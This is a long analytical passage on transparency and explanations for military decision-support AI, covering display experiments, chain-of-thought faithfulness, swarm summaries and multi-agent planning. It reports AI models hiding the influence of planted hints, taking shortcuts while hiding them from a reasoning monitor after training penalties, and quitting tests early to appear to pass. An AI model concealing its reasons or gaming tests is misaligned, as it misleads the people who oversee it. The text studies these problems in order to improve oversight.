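A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 63% of the time, and students who saw the plans alone did only slightly better. Showing the reasons helped students both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Showing the uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted right plans, but it led them to reject many more wrong ones. With the fullest display, they still accepted about one in five wrong plans.

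Students also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plans alone. Their workload and decision time did not increase, whereas earlier research had found that transparency made people busier and slower. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency had improved performance without these drawbacks.

### When more detail helps and when it harms

The fullest display had combined the agent's forecast with its uncertainty, so Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up that separated the two. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research programmes, reports that people again chose best when the display included uncertainty, and their workload did not rise. This time they took significantly longer to decide, but the designers had also moved the explanatory material to a separate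 area below the map, which may partly explain the delay. People may also dislike the display that helps them most. According to Bhaskara, the display with uncertainty had the lowest usability scores in an early report of the experiment, though the report included no significance tests.

Experiments with the squad robot had a different result. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, which was carrying supplies. Adding the forecast to the display helped them understand the robot's reasons and predict its actions, but showing uncertainty as well did not help further. Uncertainty may matter less to people who, like these participants, only watch a robot and don't have to accept or reject anything it proposes.

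*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured complacency by how often people accepted bad advice. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while answering messages from headquarters and looking out for threats. An agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

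In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted bad advice less often than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement, even though Chen and colleagues had given the age of a weather report as an example of what an operator should know. The age seems to have been ambiguous, because fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and participants had no good way to tell which. A display that also showed how long fog usually lasts in the area might have worked better.

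The group that saw only the reason performed best but reported the least trust in the agent, whereas Mercado's students performed best with the display they trusted most. So a commander's stated trust in a system is poor evidence that he or she is using it well.

In the second experiment, participants could also see what was happening on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. When the agent gave reasons, people who had rated themselves less prone to complacency did better than the others. Reasons may be most useful to people who have little other information. If so, a commander with good independent reconnaissance would gain less from them than one who relies entirely on the machine.

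### Which results hold up

Bhaskara compared five studies, including early reports of most of those above. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding forecasts or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. The main exception was the rejection rates in Mercado's study. In one route-planning study, people who saw how each route would affect their resources used more fuel than people who saw only the reasons. Findings on trust and usability contradicted each other. None of the studies directly tested whether transparency gave people a more accurate picture of how the agent worked, which is how it is supposed to help.

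*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a broader review that covers 17 experiments in fields including nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. Nine measured situation awareness; some of these found that transparency improved it, and the others found no effect. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased workload. The benefits were most promising where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in.

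The largest test described here had a more troubling result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one of them and was wrong a quarter of the time. In half the missions, the display included bar charts of the program's scores for each vehicle on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover it. A symbol appeared above the bars for each factor the program had taken into account, such as rain. If the program had overlooked the rain, that symbol was missing.

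With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the good advice, compared with 86% with the simpler one. They also decided about a second faster and reported less workload. But the share of bad advice they rejected barely changed, from 72% to 73%, even though the fuller display's charts contained the evidence of each error.

Tatasciore and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory to separate good judgement from mere willingness to agree. Let H be the share of good advice that people accept and F the share of bad advice that they accept, and let z convert a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

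sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Sensitivity is the ability to tell good advice from bad. Bias here is the readiness to agree with the program, and a more negative number means more readiness. The fuller display raised average sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15, but it also made the students readier to agree, moving bias from −0.25 to −0.39. If their readiness to agree had not increased, their better judgement would also have led them to reject more of the bad advice.

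About half of the students also saw a label giving the program's confidence in each recommendation, "somewhat" confident for 60% and "highly" confident for 90%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, but students rejected 74% of the bad advice with the lower label and only 64% with the higher one. Showing uncertainty did help in Mercado's experiment. That display named a particular unknown, such as the effect of fog on speed, which gives people something to check that an overall confidence figure doesn't.

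Tatasciore and colleagues report that two earlier experiments by the same research group also found that transparency made people more willing to agree with advice. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people rejected bad advice less often when transparency was higher. People's beliefs about the program's reliability also seem to matter. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, fuller transparency helped people reject bad advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People who expected the advice to be right may have stopped examining the reasons for it.

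The best-supported finding is that reasons help people accept good advice, usually without adding to their workload. The evidence that reasons help people reject bad advice is mixed, and the type of error may explain why. Mercado's students could compare the agent's reasons with a message they had just read. Tatasciore's students had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number in a chart, then work out whether it mattered. Some of the program's errors did not change which vehicle was better.

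Another question is whether the machine should recommend anything. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier experiments combined extra information with a recommendation, and that the recommendation itself may encourage people to defer to the machine. It describes an experiment designed to separate the two. A commander could, for example, see how the road and the woods compare for cover, fuel and travel time before seeing which one the software recommends.

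### A current display or an explanation on request

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes "display transparency" from "explainability", a distinction the SAT model leaves implicit. Display transparency means a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability means information about the logic behind an action or recommendation, usually provided afterward and often on request.

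Which of the two is more useful depends on how much time the commander has. If the reconnaissance vehicle suddenly leaves its route while the company is approaching the ford, the commander has seconds to react and needs to see the new route, the vehicle's condition and the expected arrival time. While planning the evening before, the commander has time to ask why the software recommends the woods and what would change that recommendation. After the mission, the commander can ask why the vehicle turned back at a stream. The answer comes too late for that mission, but it may help the commander predict what the vehicle will do at the next stream. The committee expects that in fast operations, explanations will help mainly in this delayed way.

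The distinction does not match the SAT levels exactly, because a current display can include reasons. The students in Tatasciore's study took about 11 seconds on average to make a correct decision with the bar charts in front of them. People can evidently use a few well-chosen reasons at that speed when they are shown in a fixed place on the screen, but they could not read a page of text that quickly.

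Some researchers doubt that even a good display will help in combat. The National Academies cite Miller's view that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate a machine as it works. They would have to learn how it reasons through training and briefings beforehand, or in a review afterwards. Others argue that officers need more information in real time because AI systems can learn and change, so what an officer learned in training may no longer describe a system that has since been updated. The National Academies committee left the dispute open and called for research on which approach suits which kind of operation. Both concerns are reasonable, and together they favour keeping a system's behaviour stable during an operation, or at least telling its users what has changed.

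Explanations can be risky because they may increase people's trust without giving them any meaningful new information, as happened in studies the committee cites. Secrecy can also limit what a machine explains, since a full explanation may rest on intelligence that the person asking is not allowed to see.

### From students to senior commanders

Most of the people in these experiments were not soldiers. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people without relevant expertise, typically university students or local residents. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. This has not changed much in more recent work. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which examines whether people should choose how much the display shows, begins with an experiment on 73 undergraduates.

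The experiments differ from command in more than expertise. Tatasciore's students learned after each mission whether they had been right, and had 200 missions in which to improve. Commanders may never find out what the rejected plan would have achieved. The agents in the experiments were wrong 25% or 38% of the time, and a headquarters would probably stop using software that failed so often. People are likely to check less carefully when errors are rare. However, an experienced officer may notice that a plan omits something important when a student would not. But a senior commander may see only a staff officer's summary of the recommendation, and never the display.

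Two sets of experiments with professionals make it a little less likely that the benefits of transparency are limited to students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 ship's navigators did something close to their own job, interpreting information from a system that steers vessels clear of collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

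The other set, by Skraaning and Jamieson, tested licensed nuclear operators and is less encouraging. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe it, displays that showed what the automatic controls of individual components were doing led to faster responses and lower workload. Then the researchers had an agent run the start-up of an entire plant and gave the operators separate displays of its activities. These displays brought no clear benefit, and the operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Watching the agent may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a commander's position, because the operators supervised a system that did a long, complicated job by itself.

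The finding that reasons help people use good advice will probably carry over to commanders, but the percentages will not. Mercado's 81% is not a reliable estimate of the share of bad plans that a general would reject.

### One agent, one plan and a true account

The SAT model assumes a single agent with a single plan, which was a simplification even in 2014. Chen and colleagues proposed displays for projects including one that combined planning algorithms, machine learning and intelligent agents to produce a plan. They suggested displaying reasons for the plan, such as the vehicles' speed, fuel and sensors, but not which part of the software had contributed what. If two agents disagreed about whether to take the woods or the road, and a third chose between them, the commander would see only the chosen route and the reasons for it. The model also does not cover what to show when a hundred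 vehicles each have their own state and route, which calls for a display of the group.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) described the original model as insufficient for complex military environments. The revised version makes transparency run in both directions. The agent also shows how it understands its human partner's role, and the person gives it information and corrections. In the example, the commander would tell the software that the village is clear, and the software would plan again without that constraint and update the reasons and forecast on the screen. Understanding the software's reasoning thus helps the commander direct it, because the commander can correct the belief that led to a bad plan instead of just rejecting the plan. But the revised model still centres on one person and one agent.

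Both versions also assume that the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the plan. The experiments were designed so that this was true. Mercado's agent sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but according to Bhaskara the supporting information on the display was always accurate. When Tatasciore's program failed to account for the rain, its chart correctly left the rain out. A language model can fill all three levels of the display with fluent text, and the SAT model includes no test of whether that text is true.

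## Whether a machine's stated reasons are true and help people catch errors

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the machine's output. An unfaithful explanation can still make true claims. Suppose a route planner chooses a route through the woods because almost all its training examples ran through woods. If its stated reason is that the woods offer cover, an officer can confirm the cover on a map and still not know why the planner chose that route.

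Early expert systems avoided this problem. The National Academies committee gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program that applied written rules to reach its conclusions and listed those rules to explain them. Modern neural networks have no such rules to list, so their designers must generate explanations separately, usually afterwards. When an officer asks a language model why it recommended the woods, it writes a plausible reply, with no guarantee that the reply matches the computation behind the recommendation.

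Many newer models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful, because the model uses each sentence in producing the next. But producing each word also takes a great deal of calculation that readers don't see. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment from Bar-Ilan University in which someone works on a problem at a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and can leave only one word each time. The words on the board help to solve the problem, but they don't record the thinking between them.

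### The hint test

Researchers can't read a model's true reasons directly, so they plant one and see whether the model mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) first asks a question without a hint and keeps it only if the model answers correctly. It then asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. A second model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

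acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If 40 of 100 answers switch, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The 60 unchanged answers don't count.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also averaged that rate when Anthropic ran a similar test in April 2025, while DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the same researchers found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes asking models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued plausibly for "yes" both times. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was only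 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

### Measurements from 2026

Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. An officer who receives only the recommendation and a short rationale would therefore miss most acknowledgements. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

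A model's written reasoning seems to reveal more about how it reached its answer when the problem is harder. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models either a simple hint, which stated the wrong answer, or a complex one, which the model had to work out by arithmetic. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without saying so 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answers without a hint. With complex hints, the difference was five points. This is probably because a model has to write down a hard calculation to complete it, which leaves a record of it. However, Dhoot and colleagues could not rule out that models were less willing to follow a hint once they had reasoned about it.

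This is encouraging for military planning, which is hard, but the protection may not last. Most of the eleven models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed written steps. They can also control what they write. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in Financial Express, reports that GPT-6 Astra altered its reasoning on instruction in 60.9% of cases, for reasoning of moderate length, against 1.7% for GPT-5.5. That ability makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good conduct, though it doesn't show that a model deceives anyone.

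*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models acknowledge being influenced by a person's political or ethical leanings. The models read about these leanings, for example in emails, and then answered a question such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The information arrived either in the user's message, as in the usual test, or through a software tool. All 15 models more often adopted the person's preference without acknowledging it when it arrived through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. This is the most relevant result for a headquarters because agents that scan intelligence systems get most of their information through tools.

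Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling a model to cite its sources is therefore not a reliable way to close the gap.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since any short account of a large computation must omit something. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them even though it never mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once, but extra attempts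 hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata.

The objection is a good reason not to call every omission unfaithful. But it helps a commander less, because officers cannot check a factor that the explanation leaves out, whatever the reason.

### What happens when training penalises the words

A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its reasoning might want to train it to stop. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a good score without properly doing the task. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

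Over the run, shortcut-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

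This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A military contractor could make the same mistake without noticing, for instance by penalising rationales that officers find alarming.

### What readers do with explanations

Experiments on readers have mostly tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. The display studies had mixed results, and civilian experiments help explain why.

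*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports studies in which people judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from a program about as accurate as they were. The program's advice improved their results. Explaining the advice did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

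In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. This may also explain why a fuller display helped Mercado's students reject bad advice but did little for Tatasciore's students, whose program made errors that were harder to spot.

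Fluent prose can make a wrong answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to verify factual claims. People who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who used search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance. The National Academies committee describes a related effect, in which people can trust a machine that talks "like a pilot" as much as they would trust a pilot, regardless of what it says. Commanders may likewise trust a language model because it writes like an experienced staff officer.

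Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can expose many errors even when it is imperfect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by having one model check another's coding work. In one trick, the coding model quit the tests early so that it appeared to pass. The checker caught 60% of these cases from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

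In a recent British test, however, a checker missed more violations when it could read the other model's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. The checker missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI, which published the result, did not give the number of cases or explain why the checker did worse with the reasoning. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

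Both checkers were machines, so neither result shows how well a human would do. The reply is still partly right, because a reader who finds a shortcut described in a model's reasoning has good grounds to investigate. But finding nothing suspicious there is a poor reason to stop investigating. A reader would probably do better to judge the plan before checking the reasoning for further warning signs.

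### Reading a recommended strike plan

Most of these results come from general-purpose models and civilian tasks such as exam and opinion questions, coding and mazes. The percentages will not apply to a military planning system, though the same kinds of failure could well occur there.

Suppose that at 23:00 a system recommends striking a warehouse at 02:00. Its stated reasons are that fuel trucks are there and will probably leave before dawn, that there are no homes within 300 metres, and that civilian traffic rules out a later strike on the road.

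| Part of the rationale | What the staff can verify | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source: drone photographs from 21:40 show 14 fuel trucks | The time, the place and the number of trucks in the photographs | That the system left out no later or conflicting report |
| Assumption: the trucks will leave before dawn | Whether a separate report supports it | That the plan rests on no unstated assumption |
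| Constraint: no homes within 300 metres | The distances on a current map, and the no-strike list | That the system applied the limits it does not mention |
| Rejected alternative: a later strike on the road | The expected traffic, and the likely result of that strike | That this was the real reason for rejecting it, and that the system considered other options |

The checks in the middle column can establish that the stated reasons are true and justify the strike, but not that those reasons produced the recommendation. The system might also have retrieved an email in which the commander complained that the staff were too slow to hit fuel supplies. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that a preference found this way could influence the plan without appearing in the reasoning.

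The strike may still be justified, because a sound case for it doesn't depend on how the software reached its conclusion. But the same bias could lead the system to leave out a report that the trucks carry drinking water, or to produce an equally fluent rationale for a later strike with much weaker evidence.

During a live decision, the staff can ask for the best case against the strike and look for the missing report themselves. Before an operation, they can run their own version of the hint test by including the email in some runs of an exercise and leaving it out of others. They need many runs because the plans may vary even when the inputs are the same. If the system recommends the strike in 40 of 50 runs with the email and only 15 of 50 without it, the email is affecting the plan, even if no rationale mentions it.

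## Showing the state of a whole group

A staff can check the single rationale given for a recommended strike line by line, but a swarm of 200 drones has 200 positions, headings, battery levels and tasks, all changing. No drone holds a summary of them, so someone has to design one before a commander can understand what the swarm as a whole is doing.

A map with a dot for every drone may be the right display for a small fleet. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes a project called Drone Response, says that a person needs to understand exactly what each agent is doing. But nobody can follow hundreds of dots, and the drones' positions may not be what the commander needs to see. If a swarm is choosing which of two bridges to watch, its choice depends on how many drones favor each bridge, and two drones flying side by side may favor different ones.

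A useful summary has to include the group's present state, where it is heading, how much its members disagree, and which of them are out of contact. When a swarm has settled into a stable pattern such as a flock, the pattern shows much of this, but a group that is still reaching a decision has no such pattern.

### Eight hundred dots or four icons

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display that showed every drone with one that showed none. One person supervised four "collectives" of 200 simulated drones each, modelled on bee colonies looking for a new home. Each collective had to find the most valuable target within 500 metres of its hub and move the hub there, then do it again. Drones scouted for targets, returned to the hub and recruited others to the target they favoured. A collective committed to a target when 30% of its drones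 (60) favoured it, and moved there when 50% did.

The operator could make ten undecided drones at a time support a target, tell a collective to abandon a target, or order it to move once support had reached 30%. This help matters because a collective can settle on a poor target that is easy to assess. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), which also had one person supervise four simulated collectives, reports that rules meant to reduce this bias made unsupervised collectives slower but 57% more accurate when the best target was harder to assess. Roundtree and colleagues' collectives also had bias-reducing rules.

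The first display showed all 800 drones, coloured by state, moving across a map. The second showed each collective as a rectangle with four quadrants, one each for drones that were uncommitted, favouring a target, committed to one, or moving. A quadrant grew brighter as more drones entered its state. Each target was a square, with a green half for its value and a blue half for its support from the collective that backed it most. On both displays, a click opened a window with exact figures.

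Twenty-eight people at Oregon State University used the dots, and 28 at Vanderbilt University used the icons. During the task, they answered questions at Endsley's three levels, such as which collectives were investigating Target 3 (perception), which had a majority for Target 7 (comprehension), and whether support for Target 1 would fall (projection).

| Measure | Dots | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| Perception questions answered correctly | 59% | 92% |
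| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 72% | 88% |
| Projection questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Best target chosen, when it was near the hub | 81% | 94% |
| Best target chosen, when it was farther away | 66% | 81% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

Across all decisions, people with the dots got the best target 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the same collectives in simulations without supervision. These operators made decisions faster but hardly any better. People with the icons got the best target 88% of the time, compared with 75% without supervision.

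Screen crowding does not explain the gap. By Roundtree and colleagues' calculation, objects covered slightly more of the screen for operators using the icons, because those operators kept open more of the windows that showed exact figures. Two thirds of the questions in the pool required information from those windows, so some of the advantage may come from the exact figures, which both groups could open, rather than from the icons.

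The icons also had drawbacks. People who used them reported less frustration but more mental demand. They told collectives to abandon the best target more often (44% versus 32%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the half-square of green did not make a target's value stand out enough.

They also conclude that the icons let people of differing ability perform about equally well. With the dots, people who scored higher on a test of mentally rotating shapes answered somewhat more questions correctly, and people who used computers more chose the best target slightly more often. Neither correlation appeared with the icons. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.27, and most participants had ticked the top category for computer use, which left little variation. Heavier computer users also still did slightly better on comprehension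 with the icons.

The two groups came from different universities and used different software, so the display may not explain the whole difference between them. However, the Vanderbilt group had less video game experience and slightly lower spatial scores, so it is unlikely that they did better simply because they were more able.

### Several people sharing one group

In a headquarters, several people may direct the same machines, and each also needs to know what the others have ordered. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), nine pairs of students had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area with nine real robots. Each student pointed an iPad at the robots and gave orders by dragging virtual copies of the robots on the screen. If both students commanded the same robot, it followed the later order. Each pair did the task four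 times, each time with a different kind of display.

| Mode | What each student saw | Where it ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| None | No information from the robots | Nowhere |
| Central | Tasks and headings drawn on the robots, and the partner's commands to any robot or object in view | Clarity; understanding the robots |
| Peripheral | Panels at the screen's edge for all robots and objects, and the partner's last three actions | Trust; least frustration |
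| Mixed | Both of these | Understanding the partner; following progress; least effort |

The students preferred the mixed mode overall. Their game scores did not differ significantly between modes, perhaps because the pairs improved with practice from one game to the next. With 18 people and more than two dozen measures, the finer rankings are not reliable. Mixed mode also ranked best for usability in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), a similar study with remote operators.

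Unlike a panel with an icon for every robot, a log of other people's orders can scale to hundreds of robots, because its length depends on the number of people giving orders. A commander could use the log to check whether a swarm turned east by itself or because a colleague sent it there.

### Interpretability, explainability and predictability

*Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design framework that distinguishes "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", which researchers often use almost interchangeably. In this framework, transparency is the overall concept, and interpretability, explainability and predictability are its separate parts. Together, these parts are meant to support situation awareness and, through it, well-founded trust.

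For the icons, interpretability would mean that an operator can understand that a bright quadrant means "many of these drones favour a target". The SAT model had little need to cover this step because it dealt with a single machine, and an operator can understand "fuel 70%" directly. Explainability would mean that the operator can find out why the drones favour that target, and predictability would mean that the operator can tell what the collective will do next.

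A display can help an operator predict what a collective will do without showing why. People with the icons answered 90% of the projection questions correctly, but none of the sample questions Roundtree and colleagues give is about why a collective favoured a target. An operator could forecast a move correctly without knowing whether the target was valuable or merely close. The forecasts would then start to fail when a poor target appeared next to the hub.

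Explaining a swarm's behaviour is also the least developed of the three. Earlier research had not even established what questions a swarm should be able to answer. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) reports a survey of 26 swarm experts on this.

### Two swarms with the same average

Suppose a swarm of 100 drones has to gather at one of three landing sites, where the commander will send a truck to recharge them. The sites are a chapel two kilometres due north of the launch point, a farm one kilometre west of the chapel, and a mill one kilometre east of it. In one case, all 100 drones choose the chapel. In another, 50 choose the farm and 50 choose the mill. In both cases, every drone is now halfway to its site.

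| Measure | United swarm | Split swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | 1 km north | 1 km north |
| Average progress | 50% | 50% |
| Average heading | Due north | Due north |
| Alignment of headings (1 = all the same) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| East–west spread (standard deviation) | 50 m | About 500 m |
| Support for the leading site | 100% | 50% |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.5 |

A display of the first three measures would show the same arrow, pointing at the chapel, for both swarms. A commander who trusted the display would send the truck to the chapel, but no drone from the split swarm would arrive there.

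Alignment hardly helps. It is the length of the average of all the heading arrows, each one unit long, and the two halves of the split swarm are flying only 53 degrees apart. The spread is a better warning, but an ambiguous one, since a united swarm flying in a line 1.7 kilometres wide would have the same spread. What reveals the split is a count of the drones' choices. If pᵢ is the share of drones that back site i, then

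disagreement = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the united swarm this is 1 − 1² = 0. For the split swarm it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, which is roughly the chance that two drones picked at random back different sites.

A single number can still mislead. If 70 drones backed one site and the other 30 each backed a different one, disagreement would also be about 0.5, even though the swarm would have a clear favourite. The display should therefore show the shares of at least the two leading choices. Whether a split is bad also depends on the task, since two halves of a swarm searching two valleys may be dividing the work sensibly.

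Roundtree and colleagues' collective icon has a similar limitation. If 50 of 200 drones favour a target, the "favouring" quadrant is equally bright whether all 50 favour Target 8 or they are split evenly between Targets 8 and 9. The operator has to notice the split from the target icons or open a window. Roundtree and colleagues suggest labelling the collective with its leading state and target, such as "F8" for "favouring Target 8". With 26 drones for Target 8 and 24 for Target 9, that label would make a nearly even split look like agreement.

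### Late and missing reports

Counting the drones' choices works only if their reports arrive. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams pointed out in *Transparency* (2019) that earlier research on human-swarm transparency assumed perfect communication, which real swarms will not have.

Suppose the 50 drones bound for the mill fly behind a ridge and lose radio contact. The display now has only the 50 reports for the farm, so measured disagreement falls from 0.5 to zero even though the group is still split. Radio failures are quite likely to hide a split this way, since drones that make the same choice fly over the same ground. To notice the problem, the commander would need a count of silent drones.

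The display can at least show how much uncertainty the silent drones add. If k of N drones report that they favour a target and m drones are silent, the target's true support lies between k/N and (k + m)/N. In a collective of 200 with 50 reported supporters and 20 silent drones, support is between 25% and 35%, so the commander cannot tell whether it has reached the 30% at which the collective commits. Dividing 50 by the 180 drones that reported gives 28%, which looks precise and suggests that support is still below 30%.

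Delayed reports can make a swarm look divided when it isn't. Suppose all 100 drones switch from the farm to the mill at noon, but half of their reports arrive a minute late. For that minute, the display shows 50 drones for each site, although all 100 have switched to the mill. The display combines reports of different ages, so it matches neither the information any drone holds nor the state of the swarm at any one moment. A commander who sends a new order to resolve the apparent split could cause a real one, because the order may also reach only half the swarm in time.

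One remedy is to predict the drones' movements, as the display in Walker and colleagues' experiment on delays did. The prediction can be wrong if a drone has stopped flying or changed its plan, so the display should also show how old each drone's last report is.

Something similar happened in the experiment with the icons. When a hub moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind. Drones received orders only inside the hub, so the lost ones never got the order to abandon a target and kept exploring it. The display continued to count their support, and Roundtree and colleagues think this is why some operators sent the same order repeatedly. They suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order, and removing lost drones from the map after a while. These changes would spare the operator some confusion in a simulated search, but in a military operation they would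 hide drones that were still flying over a place the commander had told them to leave. A better display would mark the order as given and show how many drones had not yet received it.

### What an abstract display predicts and conceals

The icons probably made forecasting easier because they showed support for a target, the quantity that determined what a collective did next. An operator who sees support climb from 15% to 25% can expect the collective to commit soon and has time to stop it. The arrow in the landing-site example failed because it showed the drones' average movement, while their destination depended on their choices. An abstract display helps with forecasting only if its designer knows which quantity drives the group's behaviour, and if the rule linking that quantity to the behaviour doesn't change without the commander's knowledge.

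The icons hid how the drones were moving. People with the dots could watch drones stream between a hub and a target, and may have worked out from this what people with the icons had to look up in a window. In an earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues cite, operators who had to send a swarm to one place while avoiding another did worse with abstract displays than with displays of individual robots. A commander who has to keep a swarm away from a school needs to see where the swarm's edges are, even if an icon accurately sums up what the swarm is going to do.

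Any summary also leaves out whatever its designer considered unimportant. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) notes that operators see data that software has already filtered, combined, scored and ranked, and that these design choices affect what operators can notice and care about. If 195 of 200 drones have left a target, "abandoned" fairly describes the group, but if the drones are armed, the commander needs to see the other five individually.

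## Why reasons become harder to trace when many agents share the work

A display can summarize a swarm by counting how many drones have chosen each target, because all the drones do the same job. The agents in a planning system do different jobs, such as scheduling deliveries or picking targets, and each has its own reasons. To understand why the finished plan looks as it does, a commander has to put these reasons together, and sometimes they don't include the cause of a failure.

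### Three valid plans and a failed strike

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning system whose orchestrator delegates supply, strike and intelligence collection to three agents. Suppose that on 3 March a brigade commander tells such a system to destroy an enemy gun line at dawn on 6 March. The brigade's only rocket battery is at Milford with empty launchers, and its rockets have a range of 40 km. The enemy guns are 60 km from Milford, 55 km from Colne and 35 km from Ashby.

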